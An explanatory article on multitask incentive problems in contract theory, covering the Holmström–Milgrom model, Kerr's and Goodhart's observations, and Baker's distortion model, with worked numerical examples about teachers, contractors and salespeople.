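# Multitask incentive problems: rewarding measurable work when other work cannot be measured

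## The problem: several tasks, incomplete measurement

A multitask incentive problem arises when one party wants several kinds of work from another but can measure only some of them. Tying pay to the measured work makes that work more attractive, so whoever does it may spend less time on the rest. Economists treat such problems as part of contract theory. Their standard model dates from 1991 and began from a dispute about schools.

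*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) describes a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in how their students did. Critics expected teachers to concentrate on the narrow basic skills that standardized exams cover and to spend less time on work the exams leave out, such as encouraging curiosity and creative thinking or improving how students speak and write. The critics argued that a fixed wage would be better than pay based on the limited part of achievement that schools can measure well.

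Some teachers have responded to test-based rewards by cheating. Holmström and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, caught in 1989 passing test answers to her geography students to improve her own rating. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes a much larger case in Atlanta, where investigators concluded that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test. Holmström thinks cheating is the smaller part of the problem, and that seems right. Altered answer sheets leave evidence, but a teacher who drops a class discussion to drill arithmetic breaks no rule, and the loss may never appear in any record.

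The *principal* is the party who wants work done and sets the rewards, here the school authority. The *agent* is the party who does the work and chooses how to divide effort, here the teacher. A test score is a *performance measure*, an observable quantity on which reward can depend. It is also a *proxy*, because it stands in for a goal (a well-educated child) that it does not fully capture. Scores also vary for reasons outside the teacher's control, such as an unusually easy paper or a flu outbreak in exam week, and this random error is called *noise*. *Incentive strength*, written α, is how much reward rises per unit of measured performance, so α = 0 for a teacher on a fixed salary.

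### The model with one task

Supporters of test-based pay, Holmström and Milgrom thought, were reasoning much as economists did when they modelled a job with a single task. Suppose, then, that teaching basic skills is the whole job. The agent chooses a level of effort e, which the principal cannot see. What the principal sees is measured output:

x = e + ε

Here ε is noise, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The units are such that one unit of output is worth one unit of money to the principal. Pay is a straight-line function of output:

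s(x) = αx + β

The constant β is the salary, which the agent receives whatever happens. Effort costs the agent c(e), expressed in money, and each further unit of effort costs more than the last.

The agent also dislikes risk, and pay that depends on x is risky because x is noisy. The model handles this with the agent's *certainty equivalent*, the sure sum that the agent would find exactly as good as the uncertain pay, after allowing for the cost of effort. With normal noise, and an agent whose dislike of a given gamble does not change with wealth, it comes to:

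αe + β − c(e) − ½rα²σ²

The first two terms are expected pay, and the third is the cost of effort. The last is the risk premium, the amount the agent would give up to remove the uncertainty. Here r measures how strongly the agent dislikes risk, and α²σ² is the variance of the agent's pay. Because α is squared, doubling incentive strength quadruples the risk premium.

Now the agent picks e. A little more effort brings in α of extra expected pay and costs c′(e), the marginal cost of effort, so the agent stops where the two are equal:

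c′(e) = α

Neither the salary nor the risk premium depends on e, so neither affects this choice. A higher β may persuade someone to take the job, but in this model it will not make them work harder once hired.

The principal, whom the model treats as indifferent to risk, expects to keep (1 − α)e − β. Adding the two parties' positions makes β cancel, which leaves a joint gain of e − c(e) − ½rα²σ². Both do best by agreeing on the α that makes this sum as large as possible and then using β to divide it. Raising α slightly raises effort by 1/c″, where c″ is the rate at which marginal cost climbs. Each extra unit of effort adds 1 − c′(e), which equals 1 − α, to the joint gain. Against that, the risk premium grows by rασ². Incentive strength is right when gain and loss balance, that is when (1 − α)/c″ = rασ², and solving for α gives:

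α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″)

If rσ² = 0.5 and c″ = 1, as when effort costs e²/2, then α = 1/1.5 = 2/3. The agent keeps two-thirds of the value of each extra unit and supplies effort of 2/3, for a joint gain of 1/3. Setting α = 1 would raise effort to 1, but the agent would carry so much risk that the joint gain would fall to 1/4. The *first best*, the outcome if the principal could choose effort directly, has effort of 1, no risk for the agent, and a joint gain of 1/2, so being unable to observe effort reduces the joint gain by 1/6.

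A noisier measure or a more cautious agent lowers α; with rσ² = 2, for instance, it drops to 1/3. A larger c″ also lowers α, because an agent whose marginal cost climbs steeply responds little to extra pay, and the principal would be imposing risk for little extra work. With a perfectly accurate measure, α is 1.

The assumption that pay is linear in output needs justifying. The economist James Mirrlees had shown that, with normal noise, the principal can get as close as she likes to the first best by paying a flat wage and punishing the agent severely if output falls below some very low cutoff. Holmström calls this example extremely unrealistic. It works only because the agent chooses effort once, without seeing how output is developing. A real salesperson with a monthly target can see her running total, and if the target is out of reach or already met, she has reason to delay sales until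 the next month. Under linear pay, one more sale earns her the same amount whatever she sold before, so she gains nothing by delaying it. In 1987 Holmström and Milgrom proved that linear pay is optimal when an agent of the kind described above can adjust effort continuously over the period. They considered the model best suited to piece rates and commissions over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and admitted applying it more widely because it is easy to work with.

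### The puzzle of fixed wages

The formula gives a positive α for any finite amount of noise. For α to fall to 0.05, rσ²c″ has to reach 19, which is 38 times its value in the worked example. So if the model is right, we should find performance pay almost everywhere that employers can measure output, and it should be strong wherever they can measure output well.

In practice, however, most employees earn fixed pay, as Holmström observed in 2016. He and Milgrom had already described this in 1991 as a puzzle for the theory. They gave the example of home remodelling contracts, which seldom tie payment to finishing on time, even though delays are frequent and can be very disruptive, and the completion date is very easy to observe. Commercial construction contracts commonly tie payment to timely completion.

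Many teachers work without bonuses, but people's willingness to do so doesn't explain why employers leave bonuses out of jobs with one task. Effort that the agent supplies with no reward tied to performance is *unpaid effort*. The model can include it by assuming that the agent enjoys working up to some point and finds effort a burden only beyond it. In a job with one task, a bonus adds effort on top of what the agent gives freely, and the trade-off against risk is the same as before, so the best α is too. Holmström credits the economist Oliver Williamson with another explanation, that performance measures are less trustworthy inside a firm than in a market. That may well be part of the answer, though it doesn't fit a measure like a completion date very well.

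Holmström and Milgrom looked for the rest of the answer in the employee's other tasks. When a reward for one task draws effort away from a second task that nobody can measure, the best choice can be *muted incentives*, which are weaker than would be best if the measured task were the only one. In some cases the best strength is zero, even though the measure is accurate. The critics of test-based pay were making this kind of claim, which cannot be stated in the one-task model because the agent has no other task to neglect.

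### Kerr's folly and Goodhart's law

The idea was described informally before it was modelled mathematically. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr wrote about organizations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. The revised version of his article, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), includes universities among its examples. Society hopes that professors will not neglect their teaching, but the rewards go almost entirely to research and publications, which are easier to document and count for more when a professor applies for a post elsewhere.

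Kerr describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they received too little but mostly kept quiet when they received too much, so new employees soon learned to pay whenever they were in doubt. The company also gave outstanding workers a 5 percent raise and above-average workers, a category that in practice included nearly everybody else, 4 percent. A worker lost the whole raise after three absences or late arrivals within six months. Kerr remarks that the company got attendance rather than the performance it was hoping for.

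Kerr offered four reasons why organizations reward one behaviour while hoping for another. Two concern measurement: managers like simple, quantifiable standards, and some parts of a job are much more visible than others. The other two are that the people in charge are sometimes hypocrites who wanted the rewarded behaviour all along, and that they sometimes put fairness or morality ahead of efficiency. Kerr's folly is therefore broader than the multitask problem, and some cases of it may not be follies. Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward system that seems inconsistent can be a sensible way to do so.

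Kerr's examples are weak evidence because he picked them for having gone wrong. His remedy was to find out which behaviour the current system rewards and then reward the desired behaviour instead. That is good advice when the desired behaviour can be measured, but not much help to a school that wants curiosity. Kerr recognized that some employees care about doing a job well without any formal reward, but he called an employer who benefits from this only a "fortunate bystander". Holmström and Milgrom gave that employer an active role, which is to avoid creating rewards that draw such employees away from doing the job well.

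Goodhart's law dates from the same year as Kerr's original article. In the early 1970s central banks had begun to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", wording that Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) still use in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*. He meant it half as a joke, and his own account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes it as a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

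Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known version of Goodhart's law in a 1997 article about audits of British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship, gives her article as the source. Her wording is a little too strong for most purposes, and a more careful version is that a measure becomes a worse guide to a goal once someone uses it as a target.

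Test-based pay shows one way this can happen. Before there is a bonus for high scores, they may be a fair sign of good teaching in general. Once the bonus is in place, some high scores come from hours that used to go to essays and discussion, so scores are a weaker sign of how well the teacher does the rest of the job. They can still be worth using, but a principal can't work out from Goodhart's law how much to pay for them or when to stop. That requires a model of how the agent allocates effort.

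In all these cases the principal and the agent are separate people or organizations. But an agent can also consist of parts, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of agents, discusses parts whose goals are narrower than the agent's own. A *component* is a part that does some of a larger agent's work, such as the part of a house-building system that designs only the stairs. It may be rewarded separately from the other parts, based on a proxy for what the larger agent, *the whole*, is trying to achieve. The question is whether such a component would neglect the goals of the whole that nobody measures, as the critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity.

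## The case for weak incentives: the Holmström–Milgrom model

Holmström and Milgrom extended the one-task model by letting the agent choose several efforts at once. They wrote these as a list, or vector, t = (t₁, …, tₙ), with one entry for each task. For a teacher, t₁ might be the time spent on basic skills and t₂ the time spent on discussion and essays. The agent bears a private cost C(t) that depends on the whole list, so an hour of drill can make an hour of discussion more tiring than it would otherwise be. The work is worth B(t) to the principal, who cannot see t. She sees only one or more performance measures:

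x = μ(t) + ε

Here μ(t) is the average measured performance that the efforts produce, and ε is normally distributed noise. Pay is αx + β, with a separate α for each measure if there are several.

The principal may have fewer measures than there are tasks, and she may be unable to measure B, the full value of the work. If she could measure B and the agent did not mind risk, she could pay the agent B, charge a fixed fee for the job, and leave the agent to divide effort well. A school authority can't do this with a teacher, because nobody can reliably measure the full value of a year's teaching.

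### Why linear pay is a reasonable assumption

With several measures, the principal could write contracts more elaborate than a linear one. For example, a school might pay a bonus only to teachers whose classes pass a threshold in every subject. Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, gave conditions under which such contracts are no better for her than linear ones. In their model, the agent works through many short periods, and in each period one of several kinds of event occurs, such as a sale or a breakdown. The best contract pays a set amount for each event of a given kind, regardless of the order in which events occur.

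Their continuous-time result also covers several tasks. The agent's effort affects several running totals, which also move with random shocks, and under linear pay the agent keeps effort constant. The 1991 model assumes that pay is linear and that the agent chooses effort once without revising it. Neither assumption is realistic, but together they give the same answer as a model in which the agent can keep revising effort and the principal can write any contract.

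The proof needs special assumptions, which Acemoglu (2020) sets out in *Labor Economics, 14.661. Lecture 5*. The agent cares only about money held at the end of the period, counts effort as a deduction from that money, and dislikes a given gamble equally at every level of wealth. If a good month made people less keen to earn more, the best α would probably vary with results so far. A constant division of effort also suits piecework better than a long project, where the most useful thing to work on keeps changing. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) studies a case of this kind, in which an investor cannot observe what an entrepreneur is working on.

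### The best strength when one task has no measure

Suppose there are two tasks and only task 1 has a measure, x = t₁ + ε, where the noise has variance σ². The agent's certainty equivalent is:

αt₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

Write C₁ and C₂ for the marginal costs of effort on the two tasks. The agent raises t₁ until its marginal cost equals α, and raises t₂, which earns nothing, until its marginal cost is zero:

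C₁ = α and C₂ = 0

The condition C₂ = 0 assumes that the agent is willing to do some of task 2 without pay and stops when doing more would become a burden.

C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task's marginal cost rises with effort on that task, and C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. The tasks are *substitutes* in cost if C₁₂ is positive and *complements* if it is negative. If the principal raises α slightly, the agent does more of task 1. To keep C₂ at zero, the agent also changes t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂ for each extra unit of t₁, which is a cut if the tasks are substitutes. After both adjustments, t₁ has risen by 1/(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) per unit increase in α.

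As with one task, the best contract maximizes the joint gain, here B − C − ½rα²σ². Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the principal of one more unit of effort on each task. An extra unit of t₁ adds B₁ and costs the agent α, so it contributes B₁ − α. It also displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of task 2, which were worth B₂ each and cost the agent nothing at the margin. Against this the risk premium rises by rασ². At the best α the net gain from a small increase equals the extra risk premium:

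(B₁ − α − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) = rασ²

Solving for α gives:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

(Some scanned copies of the 1991 paper have lost the square on C₁₂ in the denominator. Acemoglu prints it.)

If the tasks do not interact, C₁₂ is zero and the formula reduces to the one-task version, with B₁ in place of 1. Otherwise, the numerator is the value of another unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. α should therefore be lower when the unmeasured task is more important or the two tasks compete more strongly. The denominator slightly offsets this effect, because an agent who can take time from task 2 responds more readily to a reward on task 1, so each unit of risk yields more measured effort.

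Holmström and Milgrom pointed out that the formula includes the interaction between the tasks in the agent's cost, but not their interaction in the principal's value. If a day of drill leaves a teacher too tired for discussion, this affects α directly, whereas if discussion makes basic skills more useful to a pupil, this affects α only by changing B₁ and B₂.

### An example with numbers

Let the agent's cost be:

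C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁·t₂ − (t₁ + t₂)

The last term represents unpaid effort, because it makes the first part of each task enjoyable. The number k shows how strongly the tasks compete. Here C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1 and C₁₂ is k. If a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the principal, and rσ² = 0.5 as in the one-task example, the formula becomes:

α = (1 − k) / (1 + 0.5(1 − k²))

When k = 0, the tasks do not compete, and α is 0.67, the same as when task 1 was the whole job. It falls to 0.36 at k = 0.5. At k = 0.9 it is 0.09, the best value among those low enough to keep the agent working on both tasks. When the tasks are complements, with k = −0.5, α rises to 1.09. The principal then pays more for each unit of measured work than that unit is worth by itself, because the agent also does half a unit more of task 2 for every extra unit of task 1.

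With k = 0.5, the agent's choices and the joint gain at four incentive strengths are:

| Incentive strength α | Effort on measured task, t₁ | Effort on unmeasured task, t₂ | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed wage) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.36 (best) | 1.15 | 0.42 | 2.12 |
| 0.67 (best for task 1 alone) | 1.56 | 0.22 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.75 |

A principal who ignored task 2 and applied the one-task formula would set a bonus strength of 0.67. She would still do slightly better than with a fixed wage, but would lose about two-thirds of the gain from the best bonus. Any strength above 0.73 is worse than no bonus. The first best, with effort of 1.33 on each task, has a joint gain of 2.67, and no contract based on task 1 alone comes close to that.

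Moving from 0.36 to 0.67 raises the total value of the work in this example by about 0.20. But it also raises the agent's cost of effort by about 0.21 and the risk premium by about 0.08, and the principal has to cover both increases through the salary. The cost of effort rises because the agent puts more effort into a task that is already tiring and neglects one that would still be pleasant.

Measured output rises all the way down the table. Acemoglu shows that, in the model generally, a stronger reward always produces more of the measured task. The one-task model also predicts this, so finding higher output after a bonus is introduced doesn't distinguish between the one-task and multitask models. Distinguishing between them would require looking at work that the bonus doesn't cover.

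The best incentive strength can be zero even in this mild case. This happens when k is still 0.5 but a unit of task 2, the unmeasured task, is worth 2 instead of 1. An extra unit of task 1 is worth 1 but displaces half a unit of task 2, which is also worth 1, so the numerator of the formula is zero and so is the best α. The noise σ² appears only in the denominator, so the best α would be zero even if the principal could measure task 1 perfectly. The resulting fixed wage yields a joint gain of only 2.67, against a first best of 4.67, because the agent does far too little of task 2, but the principal can't do better when she can reward only task 1.

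If the unmeasured task were worth more than 2, the formula would make α negative, and the principal would want to charge the agent for measured output. Holmström and Milgrom also considered an agent who can always reduce measured performance at no cost. Such an agent would respond to a negative α by doing so, so the principal would do best to set α at zero whenever the unmeasured task is worth more than 2.

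### A fixed wage for the home contractor

In the example, the agent finds a mixture of tasks less tiring than one task alone. Holmström and Milgrom also studied the case where C depends only on total time, t₁ + t₂, so an extra hour is equally tiring on either task. They used this version to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time.

Let t₁ be the attention a contractor gives to timely completion, which the homeowner can measure, perhaps with some noise. Let t₂ be the attention given to courtesy, detail and helpful advice, which she cannot measure. The model makes two further assumptions:

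- The contractor is content to work for a total time t̄, greater than zero, without any bonus. Below t̄, more work is pleasant or at least costless, and beyond t̄ it is a burden, so C is lowest at t̄.
- The unmeasured work is essential. More of either kind of attention makes the job more valuable, but if t₂ is zero the job is worth nothing to the homeowner, however quickly it is finished.

Under Proposition 1 of the 1991 paper, the best linear contract then pays a fixed wage (α = 0), even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. The proof compares this contract with ones in which α is positive or negative.

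Under a fixed wage, the contractor works t̄ hours in total. Neither kind of work pays extra and an hour of either takes the same effort, so the contractor does not mind how the time is divided and follows the homeowner's wishes. She asks for the division that makes the job most valuable, and that value, B*, is positive. The contractor's pay carries no risk, so the joint gain is B* − C(t̄).

If α is positive, moving an hour from detail to speed raises the contractor's expected pay and leaves the contractor's cost C unchanged. The contractor therefore spends no time on detail, and the job is worth zero. The joint gain is then −C(t₁) − ½rα²σ². This is at most −C(t̄), because C is lowest at a total time of t̄, so it is at least B* below the joint gain under a fixed wage.

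With a negative α, speed reduces pay, so the contractor spends all of t̄ on detail. The homeowner could ask for the same division under a fixed wage without putting any of the contractor's pay at risk. She therefore gains nothing by making α negative, which completes the proof.

This argument doesn't depend on the risk premium. It holds even when r = 0 or σ² = 0, although in the one-task model the strongest incentive, α = 1, would be optimal in either case. The size of the reward doesn't matter much either. When k = 1, the worked example becomes purely a matter of how the contractor divides time between the tasks. Suppose the job is worth 2√(t₁t₂), which is zero if the contractor neglects either kind of work. The joint gain is 1.5 under a fixed wage but just under 0.5 with α = 0.01, because even the smallest bonus leads the contractor to spend every hour on the measured task.

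The result doesn't depend on linear pay either. If the measure has normally distributed noise, an extra hour on speed raises expected pay at least a little under any bonus that rises with measured speed or jumps at a deadline, so the contractor spends no time on detail. If the measure were perfectly accurate, the homeowner could set a deadline that the contractor can meet comfortably, and the contractor would spend the remaining hours on detail if asked. But the homeowner could get the same outcome with a fixed wage.

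Commercial construction contracts, unlike homeowners' contracts, do reward timely completion. Holmström and Milgrom attribute this to commercial buildings being more standardized, which lets buyers specify and check quality, so a contractor who rushed would fail the checks. In a footnote, they mention another possible reason for the difference: homeowners often change the design partway through, and each change would nullify a clause about the completion date. Both explanations seem plausible, and the difference between the two kinds of contract doesn't show which is right. Holmström and Milgrom also note that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing and that employers who use them often monitor quality carefully. Their model explains this pattern, which design changes by homeowners wouldn't.

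Holmström and Milgrom thought the same reasoning applied to teamwork. If people divide their time between their own projects and a team's, and nobody can tell who contributed what to the team, then rewarding individual projects will draw effort away from the team. For this reason, they expected piece rates to be especially harmful in large hierarchies.

### How much the result depends on its assumptions

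The fixed-wage result relies on three assumptions: more effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, the unmeasured task is essential, and the agent exerts some effort even without incentive pay. How far the result applies to real jobs depends on what happens when each assumption fails.

Few pairs of tasks compete hour for hour in the way that Proposition 1 assumes. After a morning of arithmetic drill, many teachers would find an hour of discussion less tedious than another hour of drill. In the worked example, k is then below 1. If the job is still worth 2√(t₁t₂), the best α is zero at k = 1, about 0.005 at k = 0.9 and about 0.15 at k = 0.5. So when tasks are imperfect substitutes, the best α is usually positive and a fixed wage is only an approximation, though it can be a very good one. At k = 0.9 the best bonus raises the joint gain by less than 0.1%, which is probably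 less than the cost of administering it.

The conclusion reverses if the tasks are complements. If children who read fluently are easier to hold a discussion with, a reward for reading scores also makes discussions less tiring for the teacher, and the supporters of test-based pay have the better argument. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledged that their time-allocation model rules this out by assumption. Their general formula allows it, and the sign of C₁₂ determines whether the second task is a reason to weaken the reward or to strengthen it. For most jobs nobody has measured C₁₂, so treating the tasks as substitutes is only a first guess, though a sensible one because time spent on one task is not available for another.

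The argument that strong competition between tasks favours weak incentives also requires that more of the measured task cannot make up for losing the unmeasured one. In the earlier example, a unit of either task is worth 1, whatever the agent does on the other. At k = 0.9 the formula gives α = 0.09 and a joint gain of 1.60. But if the principal sets α at 0.67, the agent drops task 2, works hard on task 1, and the joint gain is 1.83. When two tasks compete this closely and the principal would accept either in place of the other, she does better to give up the unmeasured one and reward the measured one strongly. In this example that happens once k passes about 0.7. This is why it matters that Holmström and Milgrom state their formula only for solutions in which the agent works on both tasks. Critics of test-based pay have to believe that more arithmetic cannot make up for lost curiosity, which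 is not unreasonable.

Suppose the agent enjoys neither task, so that the last term of the cost function disappears. Under a fixed wage (α = 0), the agent then does no work. With a positive α, the agent works only on task 1, because task 2 is costly from the first unit of effort and earns nothing. Acemoglu points out that if effort on the unmeasured task always has a positive marginal cost, there is no way to induce any of it. Unless the tasks are complements, the principal can do no better than to treat task 1 as the whole job and set α at 0.67. If task 2 is essential, no contract makes the job worth offering.

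Weak incentives may not be best even when the agent would do a little work unpaid. In the example with k = 0.5, where the best strength was 0.36, suppose the agent enjoys the work half as much, so that the last term is −½(t₁ + t₂). If the principal keeps α at 0.36, the agent does some of both tasks and the joint gain is 0.955. If she raises α to 0.67, the agent stops doing task 2, but the joint gain is very slightly higher, at 0.958. The argument for weak incentives therefore requires agents who would do a worthwhile amount of the unmeasured task without incentive pay.

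In the one-task model, it made no difference whether people liked their work, and Holmström (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, complains about papers that dismiss incentive models for assuming that people don't like it. With several tasks, it matters a good deal. Holmström and Milgrom said so in a footnote to the teacher example, explaining that they assumed teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without being paid to.

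Proposition 1 also assumes that an agent who is indifferent between two divisions of effort will choose the one the principal prefers. But a contractor on a fixed wage who slightly prefers carpentry to talking to the homeowner is not indifferent, and could spend all of t̄ on carpentry. When effort moves freely between tasks, a small private preference has the same effect as a small bonus. A fixed wage removes one source of bias in how the agent divides effort, but gives the agent no reason to divide it well.

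### Holmström's later lessons

In his Nobel lecture, Holmström drew three lessons from this work. The first is that there are two ways to encourage a task that is hard to measure. The principal can pay for it directly, using whatever poor measure she has, or she can reduce the reward for competing tasks, so that the agent gives up less by working on the hard-to-measure one.

His example is a salesperson whose sales the firm can count exactly but whose effect on its reputation it can judge only from customer feedback, which is noisy and selective because unhappy customers are more likely to write in than happy ones. The firm should pay the salesperson the full value of each extra sale if the two tasks don't compete for effort, and somewhat less if they do. At full value, the salesperson keeps selling until the last sale is worth only as much as the effort it takes. Giving up that sale therefore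 loses almost nothing on balance, and the salesperson can use the freed effort to improve the firm's reputation.

The solution in Holmström's slides shows how the two methods combine. Let task 1 have a perfect measure and task 2 a measure whose noise has variance σ₂². The best strengths are:

α₂ = B₂ / (1 + rσ₂²C₂₂)

α₁ = B₁ − rσ₂²C₁₂α₂

With k = 0.5 again and each task worth 1, the best incentive strengths are 0.83 for task 1 and 0.67 for task 2 when rσ₂² is 0.5. They fall to 0.67 and 0.33 when rσ₂² is 2, and to 0.56 and 0.11 when it is 8. If task 2 cannot be measured, they are 0.5 and zero. The reward for task 1 falls from 0.83 to 0.5 only because the measure of task 2 gets worse. As that measure deteriorates, the direct method matters less and the indirect method matters more.

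Holmström's second lesson is that a principal may be right not to reward an activity at all, even if it can be measured perfectly. He observes that employees tend to like accounting measures they can control, such as costs, but he thinks a measure's accuracy on a few tasks is sometimes a reason not to base pay on it. One of his illustrations is the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which had many causes. He suggests that pressure on the company's exploration arm for measurable results was probably one of them. Safety is easy to trade away for visible results because a short delay in repairing a backup system seems to carry little risk.

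The third lesson, which he calls the most general, is that a principal should consider all of an agent's tasks together when setting the reward for any of them. This follows from the formula, in which α for task 1 depends on B₂ and C₁₂. The lesson is hard to apply because the principal especially needs to know about the work she is least able to observe.

Holmström had learned some of this from a mistake he made as a young planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate, where he proposed charging factories for the money they borrowed at a price set partly by a market-like process. By 2016 he thought that attempts to bring the market inside the firm were generally misguided, and that firms typically did best to avoid strong financial incentives.

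People on a fixed wage still hope for promotion and want to impress their superiors, and Holmström notes that these career incentives cause much the same trouble as bonuses. Some parts of a job are more visible than others, and an ambitious employee will concentrate on those. In the model, the effective α for visible work can be well above zero even when the contract sets it at zero. Holmström suggests that basing raises and promotions on seniority may mute career incentives that would otherwise be too strong or too short-sighted.

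Competition between employers can also prevent them from choosing the α that the model recommends. The 1991 model has one principal and one agent, who together pick the contract with the largest joint gain. In *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole modelled firms that compete for talented staff whose ability they cannot observe directly. Performance pay attracts the most able, so each firm raises it to win them, which shifts effort away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation. The losses can be larger than those caused by a single employer with too much power over wages, which makes incentives too weak. A firm that understood the multitask problem might still pay large bonuses, because it would lose its best people if it cut them. Bénabou and Tirole find that a legal cap on bonuses can help.

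## The case for better measures: distortion rather than noise

Weak incentives limit the harm that a poor performance measure can do, but they don't improve the measure. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), by the economist George Baker, examines what makes a measure poor. Baker described a principal who should offer weak incentives even though the agent is indifferent to risk and chooses only one kind of effort. Noise does no harm with such an agent, so the reason for weak incentives is *distortion*, a mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises the principal's value. Where distortion is the main problem, a principal has good reason to look for a better measure before she gives up on rewarding performance.

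### When the agent knows more than the principal

Baker assumed that value is too complex for a court to verify, so a contract must tie pay to a measure instead. A unit of effort adds v to value and m to the measure, and both numbers change with circumstances. The agent sees them before choosing effort, but the principal never does. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes some days when hard work raises both value and the measure, others when it raises only value, and others when a little work raises only the measure. For example, a mechanic who earns commission on repairs can see which cars need work, while the garage owner sees only the revenue.

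Let v and m both average 1, with standard deviations σV and σP, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Effort e costs e²/2. An agent who receives α per unit of the measure (Baker writes b for α) gains αm from each unit of effort, and so chooses e = αm. The expected joint gain is then α times the average of vm, minus ½α² times the average of m². Those averages are ρσVσP + 1 and σP² + 1, so the best incentive strength is:

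α = (ρσVσP + 1) / (σP² + 1)

Suppose that v is either 0 or 2, with equal chances, and that the same is true of m. Both standard deviations are then 1, and the result depends only on ρ:

| Correlation ρ | When effort raises the measure | Best α | Share of first-best joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the days when it raises value | 1 | 100% |
| 0 | On days unrelated to those when it raises value | 0.5 | 25% |
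| −1 | Only on the days when it adds no value | 0 | 0% |

In the middle row, the agent works only on the days when effort raises the measure, which are half of all days. The work is worthless on half of those days, but the principal still has to cover its cost through the salary. The agent also rests on many days when work would have been valuable. A stronger bonus would increase both useful and useless work, and the cost of the two rises faster than the benefit.

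A principal can't estimate ρ by checking whether the measure tracks value. A firm's earnings this year may track its long-run value closely, because a good market raises both. But a manager who cuts research raises earnings and lowers value, so ρ can be negative for the decisions the bonus is meant to influence. According to Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, Baker used this distinction to explain why a school system might give standardized tests but not base teachers' pay on the scores. The distinction also makes Goodhart's law more precise. A measure's usefulness as a target depends only on how the agent can affect the measure and the goal, while their past correlation also reflects whatever else moved them together.

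### Distortion as an angle

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk. The model has several tasks, like Holmström and Milgrom's, and represents distortion as an angle.

The vector e lists the agent's effort on each task. Value is p·e, where p lists what a unit of each effort is worth, and the measure is g·e, where g lists how much a unit of each effort raises it. (The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.) Effort costs the agent ½|e|², half the sum of the squared efforts, so working harder on one task does not raise the cost of effort on another. For now, the model leaves out noise.

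The agent maximizes αg·e − ½|e|² and chooses e = αg. By changing α, the principal can make the agent work more or less, but always in the proportions that g dictates. The joint gain is αp·g − ½α²|g|², which is largest when:

α = p·g / |g|²

At that strength the joint gain is (p·g)²/(2|g|²). In the first best, effort is e = p and the joint gain is ½|p|². Dividing the one by the other gives the share of the first best that the measure can deliver:

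(p·g)² / (|p|²|g|²) = cos²θ

Here θ is the angle between p and g. Baker used the cosine itself as his index of alignment, and Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, pointed out that its square is the share of the first-best joint gain that is achieved. Small distortions therefore do little harm. The principal loses about 3% of the first best at 10 degrees, a quarter at 30, three-quarters at 60, and all of it at 90. The state-of-the-world model follows the same rule, with days in place of tasks, and the angle in the middle row of the table is 60 degrees.

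Holmström gives an example in which the second activity is manipulation. The principal values only task 1, so p = (1, 0), but the agent can raise the measure equally well by manipulating it, so g = (1, 1) and the angle between p and g is 45 degrees. The best α is ½, and the agent puts ½ into real work and ½ into manipulation. The work is worth ½ and the two efforts together cost ¼, leaving a joint gain of ¼, compared with ½ in the first best. With α = 1 the agent would do the first-best amount of real work, but manipulation would also rise to 1, the total cost would equal the value of the work, and the joint gain would be zero. The principal pays for the manipulation even if she never detects it, because nobody would take the job unless the pay covered all the effort it required.

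A measure can also leave out something valuable. Suppose both tasks are worth 1, so p = (1, 1), but the measure responds only to task 1, so g = (1, 0). The angle is again 45 degrees and the principal again loses half of the first best, but the best α is now 1. The angle is enough to work out how much a measure is worth, but not how strongly to reward it. As with Holmström's salesperson, a full-strength reward does no harm when the tasks don't compete.

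The two models therefore give different reasons for muted incentives. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a bonus displaces useful work that the agent would have done anyway, while in Baker's it leads the agent to do work that nobody wants. Holmström regards both as special cases of one general model and thinks that which is more natural depends on the context. A test that omits essay-writing fits Holmström and Milgrom's model, and a test that pupils can pass by memorizing past papers fits Baker's, though many tests have both faults.

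### Trading distortion against noise

With noise of variance σ² and an agent whose dislike of risk is r, the best α falls to p·g/(|g|² + rσ²), and the share of the first best becomes:

cos²θ × |g|² / (|g|² + rσ²)

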